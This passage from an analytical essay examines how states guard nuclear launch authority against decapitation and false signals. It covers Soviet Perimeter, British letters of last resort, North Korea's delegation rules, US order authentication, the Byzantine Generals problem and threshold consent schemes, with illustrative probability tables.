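The leaders' condition may have been another reason, because the general staff had to worry that they would hesitate as well as that they might be assassinated. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, cite a general who saw Leonid Brezhnev tremble at a 1972 exercise when his officers asked him to push a button. Brezhnev asked whether it was definitely an exercise. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the military tested Perimeter, spent much of his time in hospital.

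Thompson's account of the procedure comes mainly from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build the system. Perimeter lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored ground shock, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether any links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If one did, and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone who could order a counterattack was still alive. If none worked, the power to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

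*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that the general staff's message activating Perimeter and its sensors also carried part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower ranks from firing. Once a radio station near Moscow received the message, it could issue a valid launch order without further permission. This was in practice a form of pre-delegation, although it lasted only for the crisis and gave launch authority to a bunker rather than an admiral.

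The duty officers sent their order to command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads, so they did not have to reach hundreds of missile crews. During a flight of about thirty minutes, these rockets would pass over the missile fields and transmit the order directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews. According to Beudot's summary of Hoffman, this appealed to the military because many officers who received a launch order in earlier exercises had tried to telephone headquarters to confirm it. After one accidental alert, all but one of the officers either did nothing or called back. The rockets avoided this confusion, but they also bypassed hundreds of people who might have noticed a mistake.

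On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired forty minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later learned that it had been an exercise of Perimeter, from Russians who had designed and operated the system and from American officials. The general staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. In flight the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east.

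The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked but much weaker evidence that the sensors did, since in Blair's account the general staff started the sequence and no explosion, real or simulated, triggered the launch. Yarynich's obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system as partially automatic and dates its entry into service to 1985.

The United States had much of the same equipment. Thompson notes that it built command rockets and a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but never joined them into one system because it feared an accident. It relied instead on the crews of its airborne command posts.

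### How automatic it was

Blair and Yarynich agree that people staffed the bunker but disagree about their role. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. He still called it automated retaliation in 2014. Yarynich insisted that the team had a choice. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the facility "can" launch, and he stressed the word. Hoffman's account in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* is close to Yarynich's. He writes that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic design and built a semi-automatic one, which left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker.

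These accounts may well describe the same room, since one observer can see a team with a checklist and a switch as part of the machine while another sees it as a safeguard. Yarynich called the officers a last layer of sanity and wondered why they would fire when half the globe was already in ruins, but when Thompson asked what he would do in the bunker, he could not say. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally press the button.

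Other Soviet officials denied that an automatic trigger ever existed. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed many of them for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and two of his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on General Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the general staff on doctrine, said the military had explored such systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

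Several other interviewees told the same team that the automatic trigger had gone into service, but only for use in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described a version in which the bunker crew plays no part. As Rijmenants (2010) summarises it, the leaders unblock a no-fire mechanism, after which a flash, a shock or radiation is enough to launch the command rockets.

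The high command most likely rejected a design without people and accepted one with them. Yarynich told Thompson that the military had turned down several fully automatic systems before 1985. Surikov's story fits this, because Akhromeev took over the general staff only in September 1984, shortly before the test, but Kataev's version does not. All of these men were relying on memory, and Hines wrote up Surikov's interview from notes instead of a recording. Yarynich had also helped build the system and was proud of it. The evidence best supports a semi-automatic Perimeter, but no published Soviet document settles the matter.

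### The claim that it restrained Soviet leaders

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar warning and fears losing his missiles is under pressure to launch on warning, which means firing before any enemy warhead has landed. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow without him if the attack was real and that nothing would happen if the radar had picked up a flock of geese. Nuclear explosions at home are also much easier to confirm than launches thousands of miles away.

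The reasoning is sound, but there is little sign that the Soviet Union followed it in practice. Blair points out that it also adopted launch on warning, so Perimeter supplemented the policy it was meant to make unnecessary. Surikov told Hines in 1993 that the basic Soviet posture had been to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack and respond. Burr and Savranskaya give a milder account, in which Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980. But if the engineer who designed the trigger had so little faith in retaliation, a frightened party leader is unlikely to have had more. The claim also comes from people with an interest in presenting the system as a safeguard.

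Activating Perimeter creates a risk of its own. A broken cable and an earthquake have no effect on the system while it is dormant, but once it is active, the two together could put the decision to retaliate in the hands of three officers. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes Soviet leaders activating the system as soon as they detect possible incoming missiles, so a false radar warning would have been one of the most likely reasons for turning it on.

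Russia appears to have kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily on modernisation, and Yarynich said in 2009 that upgrades were continuing. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the system was still in place but, as far as he understood, not on hair-trigger alert. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told him it was now "just another cog in the machine". Thompson also said that nobody in the United States had up-to-date information. Beudot later described Perimeter as operational, but relied on an article from 2008. Perimeter probably still exists in some form, but its current sensors, crew and place in Russian plans are unknown outside Russia.

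### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps one of its four nuclear missile submarines on patrol at all times. By all public accounts, the crew can fire without a code from ashore, but the commander still needs to know what to do if the government has been destroyed and no order can arrive. Each new prime minister therefore writes the commander of each boat a sealed instruction, called a letter of last resort, to read in that event. The letter stays in force from the day it goes aboard, so nobody has to activate it in a crisis.

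Much of what people repeat about British prime ministers' letters to nuclear submarine captains is hearsay. The *Guardian* wrote in 2016 that the captains' options were "said to include" putting themselves under American command if the United States is still there, going to Australia, retaliating, and using their own judgment. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer, the newsletter 20 Working Days asked the Ministry of Defence for documents about these options. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (tompashby, 2026) prints the correspondence. The ministry replied on 16 July that it held no information on the matter, that the prime minister of the day writes the letters, and that the Cabinet Office administers them.

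The reply neither confirms nor refutes the four options. If the Cabinet Office runs the process, the ministry may never have had the list. The newsletter has sent the Cabinet Office the same questions. A prime minister can presumably also write something that is not on any list.

In 2015 the ministry refused to say whether it held any such letters. An internal review then called this refusal "overly-cautious", confirmed that the letters exist, and said they are kept only until a later version replaces them. The Cabinet Office said the same year that it did not have the old ones either. This supports the common story that officials destroy a departing prime minister's letters. No document supports the further claim that they destroy them unread, though it would be odd to keep the contents secret for years and then open the envelopes.

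The checks a commander makes before opening the letter are also known only from hearsay. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the officials involved, a commander who loses contact works through a series of tests, one of which is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. No government document confirms this. The radio test is a sensible way to check whether Britain still exists, because an accident is unlikely to silence a national broadcaster for days. But the commander could not learn from it who was running the country. If an enemy had captured the prime minister and left the BBC broadcasting, the letter would stay in the safe and the commander would go on obeying the orders he received.

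The reported options differ in who makes the final decision. An order to retaliate is the dead prime minister's decision, though the commander and his crew still have to carry it out. "Use your own judgment" leaves the decision to the commander, giving him more freedom than any of Eisenhower's generals had. Joining the Americans or sailing to Australia passes the decision to another government. The advantage is that its leaders can find out who attacked and whether the war is still going on, neither of which the prime minister could know when writing the letter.

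Until a missile leaves the boat, a genuine order from a surviving authority can stop the process. After that nothing can.

### North Korea's law and its constitution

North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over their use, which the text reported by TASS calls "monolithic command". *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the law also orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system.

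The condition in this clause is very broad. Bombing a radio mast could put the command system in danger while Kim was still alive and able to give orders. The Soviet officers could launch only if there had been nuclear explosions and the general staff had gone silent.

"Automatically" could mean that a person, rather than a machine, orders the strike. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that a senior official might be responsible for authorising strikes if Kim died. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* compares the clause with Perimeter and predicts that North Korea will try to build something similar in the long term, depending on its technology. The only public evidence for such a system is the wording of the law, so it seems safer to read the clause as requiring only an officer with standing orders.

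North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly passed a revised constitution in March 2026. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reported at the time that state media did not specify the changes. South Korea's government released the document in early May, and the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new articles side by side. The 2023 version made Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, commander of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. Article 89 of the new version gives him command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation, but it does not mention an automatic strike.

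Many news reports confused the constitutional revision with the 2022 law. Fox News (2026) covered the revision but quoted the law's clause as the new policy. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* did much the same, and quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who said that the killing of Iran's leaders had been "the wake-up call". The assembly met about three weeks after Khamenei's death, so the killings may have influenced the decision to write delegation into the constitution. They cannot explain the clause on automatic retaliation, which was already three and a half years old.

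The Institute for the Study of War counts Article 89 as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it highly probable that Article 89 only makes public an arrangement that has been in war plans for years. Both can be right, since a government may delegate for a long time before admitting it.

Under the 2022 law, a North Korean officer who has lost contact with Pyongyang must carry out the planned strike. Under Article 89, he has authority to strike only if Kim delegated it beforehand, and he may then have to decide whether to use it. Kim has reason to put off delegating, because an organisation that can fire without him is also a danger to him. The Institute for the Study of War finds it unclear whether he would delegate in practice. If he waited until the last moment, his officers would have only the 2022 clause to act on after a surprise attack.

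The 2022 wording is also the only one of these arrangements that might cover a leader's capture. A raid to seize Kim, like the one that took Maduro, would surely count as an attack that endangered the command system, even if Kim survived. But as a captive he would still hold constitutional command of the nuclear forces and could order them to stand down. According to 38 North, the assembly can no longer remove him from office.

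| | Perimeter | British letters | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who switches it on | The general staff or a high official, in a crisis | Each prime minister, on taking office | The 2022 law applies at all times; under Article 89, Kim must choose to delegate |
| What counts as proof | Nuclear explosions at home and dead links to the general staff | Loss of all contact, reportedly confirmed by further checks | An enemy attack that endangers the command system (2022); Article 89 sets no test |
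| Who decides last | By most accounts, the duty officers in the bunker | The prime minister by letter, or the commander if the letter leaves it to him | Unpublished; the nuclear command organisation if Kim has delegated |
| What can stop it | A working link and no further signs of attack, or a refusal by the officers | A genuine order, or a refusal on board | Kim, while he can communicate; no published procedure after that |

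### How often a signal of decapitation would be genuine

Real decapitations are rare, and this makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose that in any year the chance of a real decapitation is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false signal of one is 1 in 100. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that a real decapitation always produces a signal. The chance that a given signal is genuine is then

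0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

Over a thousand years there would be about ten false signals and one real one. Over fifty years, roughly the length of the Cold War, the chance of at least one false signal is about 39 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a real decapitation.

Raw warning equipment has failed much more often than this. Beudot reports more than a hundred errors in eighteen months for the American early-warning system. Damn Interesting's *The Apocalypses That Might Have Been* (2007) describes how American missile crews received an urgent alert on 9 November 1979 that Soviet missiles were in flight. A training scenario on a live computer had caused the alert. These were false warnings of an incoming attack, which is easier to imitate by accident than the destruction of a capital. Staff caught them by comparing sources and asking their superiors, but a dead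 hand has to work when the superiors do not answer.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose dead communication links wrongly confirm one false signal in twenty. False alarms then fall from ten to half of one per thousand years, and about 67 per cent of confirmed signals are genuine. But an earthquake can set off the sensors and cut the cables at the same time. If the links wrongly confirm half of all false signals, that share drops to about 17 per cent.

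Perimeter's designers could also improve these odds by leaving the system off except in a crisis. If crises fill 1 per cent of the time, nine in ten real decapitations happen during them, and false signals are spread evenly over the years, then only one in a hundred false signals arrives while the system is on. A signal received at that point is genuine about 90 per cent of the time. But false signals are probably more common in crises, when forces are on the move, communications are overloaded, and conventional bombs or hackers may be cutting lines. If half of the false signals fall in crises, the figure drops from 90 to about 15 per cent. The benefit of switching on late therefore depends almost entirely on how well the sensors perform under the worst conditions, which are also the hardest to test.

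### What a person in the last step adds

Adding a person improves these odds only if he refuses to launch more often when the signal is false than when it is real, and for that he must know something the sensors do not register. An officer who refuses half of all launches at random prevents half of the wrongful launches and half of the retaliation, so the launches that remain are no more likely to be justified.

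| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrongful launches per 1,000 years | Real decapitations answered | Launches that answer a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every signal leads to a launch | 10 | 100% | 9% |
| An officer refuses half the time, at random | 5 | 50% | 9% |
| An officer refuses 90% of false signals and 30% of genuine ones | 1 | 70% | 41% |
| No officer, but a second check that wrongly confirms 1 false signal in 20 | 0.5 | 100% | 67% |

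Even the good officer in this example does worse than a good second check, though in practice a state would want both. Officers can catch errors that no designer has foreseen. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, received satellite reports of five American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, a consideration for which the sensors had no rule.

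Perimeter's crew would have had less to go on than Petrov, because their superiors would have been silent and their instruments would have shown explosions. Thompson described the situation to Yarynich as that of an isolated soldier with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just killed everyone he knew. Such an officer adds more reluctance than knowledge to the decision, and his training is designed to overcome that reluctance. Three officers are safer than one if each can block a launch, but officers in the same bunker see the same instruments and may well persuade each other to launch.

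Giving people more time to check whether an attack has happened would help more than involving more people. Because a British submarine is hidden, its commander can spend days listening to foreign radio, trying other naval stations and finding out whether there was a war at all, without losing his missiles. A Soviet duty officer had less time, because more warheads could arrive on the silos and the command rockets. The North Korean law requires a strike "immediately", which removes most of the benefit of having a person involved. That is understandable for a country whose missiles might not survive the next hour, but North Korea probably has the poorest means of checking a signal and has allowed itself the least time to do so.

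People can also ask who was responsible for an explosion, whereas sensors detect the explosion but not whose bomb it was. A Chinese strike or an accident with a Soviet warhead could have triggered the same response as an American strike. A commander at sea might eventually learn from the radio who was responsible, but a sealed letter that reads "retaliate" does not identify the attacker.

### Secrecy and deterrence

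The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, it has likewise built a doomsday machine without yet announcing it, and the title character complains that the whole point is lost if the machine stays secret. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator at the time. The Americans, by contrast, had told Moscow about their airborne command posts so that it would know a strike on Washington could not prevent retaliation.

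The Soviet military had two possible reasons to keep Perimeter secret and give up this deterrent effect. Thompson mentions a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew how it worked. And if its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, only they had to know about it. By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to speak openly about the system, because he thought it could also deter future enemies.

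Britain acknowledges that its letters of last resort exist but keeps their contents secret, so an attacker cannot rule out retaliation even if the prime minister has privately decided against it. The secrecy is less effective when the prime minister's views are already known. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said that he would not use nuclear weapons as prime minister, which would have made his letter fairly easy to guess.

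North Korea publicly threatens to retaliate for a strike on Kim but keeps secret how the retaliation would be launched. The threat should deter such a strike if his enemies believe it, though the Institute for the Study of War worries that it could also embolden him to act more provocatively. Publishing the trigger also has drawbacks, because an enemy learns what to avoid and, in principle, what to fake. South Korea's plans already include strikes on North Korean leaders and launchers. If its generals believed that a strike on Kim alone would set off the missiles, they would have a strong reason to attack all the missiles at the same time.

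As with pre-delegation, the case for even a well-publicised dead hand depends on how many attacks it prevents. With the figures above, a system that fires at every signal causes ten wrongful launches in a thousand years. If the risk of decapitation without the system were 1 in 1,000 a year, perfect deterrence would prevent only one attack in that time, and the state would be far safer with no system. If the risk were 1 in 50, deterrence could prevent as many as twenty attacks, and the system might be worth its errors. The people who design these systems tend to believe that the enemy is about to strike, as did nearly all of the Soviet officials whom Hines and his colleagues interviewed. If they overestimate that danger, they will accept too many false alarms.

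## Checking that an order is genuine

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had to act because no orders were arriving. An officer who does receive an order has to decide whether to trust it. The United States has worked on this problem for decades, and its procedures for nuclear weapons are good at confirming who sent an order but much less good at showing whether the sender was sane, acting freely or making the right decision.

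### From the president to the missile crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's approval. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses official documents, earlier research and interviews with former officials to reconstruct the path of such an order.

A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack options. The president has a plastic card, the "biscuit", with a code on it. To order an attack, he calls a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, reads out the code to prove his identity and names the option he wants. The code guards against a caller who can only imitate the president's voice, but it doesn't unlock any weapons.

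The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the attack plan, the launch time, codes that show it is genuine, and other codes that unlock the missiles and their warheads. The centre could send it within about a minute.

Each underground launch centre for land-based missiles has a crew of two officers. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. According to Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), each officer decodes the order separately and they confirm the result aloud. They then turn their launch keys at the same moment. This two-person rule stops either officer from launching alone. In the 1970s both officers also carried a sidearm in case one tried to force the other. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order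 arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind after launch.

A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five two-officer crews, and votes from two crews are enough to launch them. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead. This is true if the six make up three whole crews, but four officers could stop the launch if each sat in a different crew. The low threshold makes sense because bombs or equipment faults might disable several launch centres at once, but it also means that one crew that doubts an order cannot stop the launch by refusing.

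### What the codes leave open

The president's code proves only that the caller has the president's card, and presidents have lost their cards. After Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin. Bill Clinton's card was reportedly missing for months. Knight-Boyle writes that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. That is hard to reconcile with the Clinton story unless nobody checked whether he had the current code.

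Matching codes show a missile crew only that the message came from a post that had the right codes. The crew can't tell whether the president gave the order, let alone whether he was drunk, coerced or misled by a false radar warning.

Even the check on the sender is imperfect. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, said he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authority. Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011) gives their number as 200 in one place and 150 in another. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space now support the president's power to give nuclear orders. The Pentagon is replacing many of them. The old equipment was hard to hack partly because it was not connected to the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects its replacements to be more exposed.

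People can notice problems with an order that a code check would miss, if they have time. Peter Feaver told a Senate hearing in 2017 that it matters whether the military is waking the president or the president is waking the military. If radar shows incoming missiles, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and nobody will use that time to ask about his state of mind. If he calls without warning and wants to start a nuclear war, there is no deadline, so people have time to question the order.

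Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that on the second kind of call he would have asked his operations centre why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. He would then have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake, and if not, told the president that he needed more information. Officers must also refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes less room for argument, because the president may ask his military advisers for their views but they must then transmit and carry out his order. The two accounts are compatible if illegal orders are an exception, though somebody would then have to judge legality very quickly. Lawyers have already reviewed the options in the book, so an order that picks one of them would look lawful from the start.

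Kehler's questions would probably stop a president who acted on a whim. They would be less effective against a captor, who could wait for a real crisis with a nuclear power and then force the president to ask for a prepared option. A duress word, which sounds like a valid code but signals that the speaker is under threat, would help if the president dared to use it. If the United States has such a word, it is secret.

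### Major Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in the Vietnam War, began training as a missile officer in California in 1973. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, but a few weeks into the course, during a discussion of pre-emptive strikes, he realised that nobody had mentioned any check on the person giving the order. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked the instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

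The instructor asked Hering to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key when the order came, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be trusting blindly in one man's judgment. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being," he said in an interview. A military judge offered to tear up the question and forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer. He lost his promotion, his flying status and his security clearance. When his appeals ran out, the Air Force made him retire, and he became a lorry driver.

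The general in charge of the Strategic Air Command, however, said that Hering always attached a condition to his promise to turn the key, such as being convinced that a launch was morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that he had never said this. Hering's letter supports his denial, but the general was describing the record of the hearings, where Hering may have gone further than he did in the letter.

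The Air Force had a serious reason to worry about officers who doubted orders. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an enemy doubts that the crews will fire. Launch officers would also be poor judges of a president's mind, since they sit underground with a message of 150 characters. But both points favor putting the check near the top of the chain of command, and Hering only wanted to hear that one existed there.

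The historian Alex Wellerstein said on Radiolab that in the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon, who was drinking and close to losing office, told two congressmen he could pick up a telephone and 60 million people would be dead in 20 minutes. Slate's account sets the remark at a White House dinner party and gives the figures as 70 million people and 25 minutes. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president.

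Schlesinger was claiming a veto he did not legally have. Some people believe the defence secretary does have one, and an account on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog states that the president must first get the secretary's agreement. William Perry, who held the post under Clinton, told Radiolab that a president did not need his consent and could go ahead even if everyone in the room objected. Knight-Boyle's description agrees with Perry's.

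Decades later, Blair said that nobody had answered Hering's question. The question came up again during the Iran war, when Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists have studied a related problem more precisely. Several parties must act on the same order, but some of them may be lying, perhaps including the one who gave it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. An American missile defence command helped pay for the work, and one of the paper's examples is a group of computers at separate sites that must act on the same radar data even if a nuclear attack destroys some of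 them.

A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander, and a traitor may do anything he likes. A successful procedure has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, the order they obey is the one he sent.

The messages are unsigned at first. Every message sent arrives intact, and the recipient knows who sent it and notices if an expected message was never sent. But a sender can lie, including about what someone else told him.

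With three generals, one traitor is enough to defeat any procedure. Call the lieutenants A and B. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but B is a traitor and tells A that his own order was to retreat. The second condition requires A to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders A to attack and B to retreat. B honestly reports his order to A. A has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again.

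By the same reasoning, B must retreat whenever the commander orders him to, whatever A reports. So when the commander is the traitor, A attacks while B retreats, which breaks the first condition. Further questions do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently gives A the same evidence in both cases.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to lieutenants A, B and C, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders, counting a missing order as "retreat". If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but C is the traitor, A hears "attack" from the commander and B, and a lie from C. He attacks, and so does B. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest. He may send them different orders, but after they exchange reports they all have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

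Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven generals and three require ten. Suppose a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the procedure can handle, so the three generals could cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so six generals are too few for two traitors.

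Larger groups also need many more messages, because lieutenants have to pass on what others reported to them. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, four generals send 9 messages, seven send 156 and ten send 3,609. Computers can exchange that many messages in a moment, but officers on a conference call could not do it in ten minutes.

### What signatures change

The problem becomes much easier if the generals can sign their messages. Suppose that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or secretly alter what he signed, and that everybody can check the signature. Then a lieutenant can no longer lie about what a loyal commander ordered, and three generals can cope with one traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure using signed messages that works for any number of traitors.

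The commander signs an order and sends it to his lieutenants, who add their own signatures and pass it on. If he signs "attack" for lieutenant A and "retreat" for lieutenant B, both soon have two conflicting orders signed by the commander, and know that he is a traitor. They then follow a rule agreed beforehand, such as retreating when his orders conflict.

In practice, a signature is a piece of data, so a lucky guess could reproduce one, though designers can make this as unlikely as they want. Stopping an intelligent forger is a cryptographic problem. Someone could also copy an old signed order and send it again, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages.

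### A real commander in enemy hands

Neither condition requires the order to be a good one. The first requires only that the loyal lieutenants agree, and the second applies only when the commander is loyal. In the story, a treacherous commander does damage by sending different orders to different people. A captor who wants a particular attack has no reason to do that, so he makes the real commander sign one order and sends it to everyone. The lieutenants compare their orders, find that they match, and all obey. They cannot distinguish this commander from a loyal one by comparing messages, however many of them there are.

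Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss computers. If a faulty sensor produces meaningless readings, their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same reading.

A good procedure of this kind therefore helps a captor. Without it, the captor's order might reach some officers late or garbled, and some might hold back while others acted. On 11 September 2001, Cheney's order stalled at an air defence centre because it was unclear. With better procedures it would have reached the pilots, but so would an order dictated by a captor. Confusion is still a poor safeguard, because it also stops lawful orders and can leave parts of an army fighting each other.

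The paper's opening version of the story offers more protection. Each general watches the enemy and sends the others his opinion, and they all follow the majority. A captor who holds one general therefore controls only one vote, and a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided.

### Requiring several people to agree

A state can require at least k of n named people to consent to its most dangerous orders, and it can build this rule into the codes. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into, say, five parts so that any three reconstruct it and any two reveal nothing about it.

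Suppose that five officers share authority and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being under a captor's control (the figures are invented). If any officer can issue an order alone, the captor fails only if all five are free. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the captor succeeds about 41 per cent of the time.

If three must consent, the captor needs at least three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three officers from five, so the chance that he controls exactly three is

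10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, or 0.81 per cent.

Adding the small chances that he controls four or five brings the total to about 0.9 per cent.

Suppose instead that no officer has been subverted, but each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable. Under the three-officer rule, a lawful order fails if three or more officers are unreachable, which also happens about 0.9 per cent of the time.

| Officers who must consent, out of five | Captor can issue an order | Lawful order blocked |
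|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With the same figures, a president who decides alone has a 10 per cent chance of being controlled by a captor and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable. Both risks are far lower if an order requires three officers out of five. Sharing the decision among more people here makes the weapons both safer and more dependable, although the always/never dilemma is often described as a straight trade between the two.

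This improvement depends on it being hard to subvert several officers at once. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one operation takes control of all five, because they meet in the same building or use the same telephone system, the captor's chance of success under the three-officer rule rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Officers under his control can also refuse to approve lawful orders. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being subverted and a further 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, lawful orders fail about 6 per cent of the time.

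Most of the officers must also be reachable. If a surprise attack leaves only a 30 per cent chance of reaching each officer, the chance of reaching at least three of the five is about 16 per cent, roughly half the chance of reaching one particular person. Shared authority therefore works much better for a decision to use nuclear weapons first, when there is time to find people, than for retaliation.

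A bill by Congressman Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey follows this division by requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a president could launch a nuclear first strike. Perry supported it. McMullen liked the idea of another check but feared that it would give an adversary reason to doubt American resolve. That objection seems stronger for the defence of allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first than for the defence of the United States itself, because the bill does not restrict retaliation. A captor could try to exploit this exception by faking an incoming attack, so that the captive president could order a launch alone.

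Lisbeth Gronlund and her colleagues proposed a smaller group, in which two officials in the line of presidential succession would have to approve any order for a nuclear attack (Gronlund 2018). If these were two particular people, a captor would need both of them as well as the president, which would happen 0.1 per cent of the time with the figures above. But lawful orders would fail 27 per cent of the time, because all three would have to be reachable. Letting any two of the next four successors approve would reduce the failure rate to about 10 per cent, nearly all of it because the president could not be reached.

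A captor could force the president to dismiss a Cabinet secretary who refused to approve an attack and put someone more willing in charge of the department. The president cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker of the House, so their refusal would be harder to overcome.

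## Deciding in advance to refuse a captured government's orders

Requiring several officials to agree protects a state only while most of them are free. If an enemy holds all of them, every check on the sender will confirm that the orders came from them. A few countries have therefore decided in peacetime that certain orders are invalid if the country's leaders have been captured, whoever signs them. Norway adopted an unusually explicit rule after seeing how officers acted without instructions in April 1940.

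### Norwegian officers without orders

Høiback (2018), in *Å skyte eller ikke skyte*, compares how Norwegian and Danish officers reacted when Germany attacked both countries on 9 April 1940. Norway wanted to stay neutral, so its coastal forts were supposed to fire warning shots at intruders and avoid starting a war. Foreign minister Halvdan Koht was determined that Norway should never end up on Germany's side, but he thought making this official policy would compromise its neutrality, so officers had to guess at it.

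Colonel Birger Eriksen commanded Oscarsborg, an old island fortress in the narrows below Oslo. Before dawn, a line of darkened warships came up the fjord. He did not know whose they were, nobody had declared war, and his superior, an admiral further down the fjord, had sent him no news or orders. He had only one trained crew for his three heaviest guns, so he added cooks to man a second. The officer in charge of the torpedoes was so uneasy that he asked for a written order to fire.

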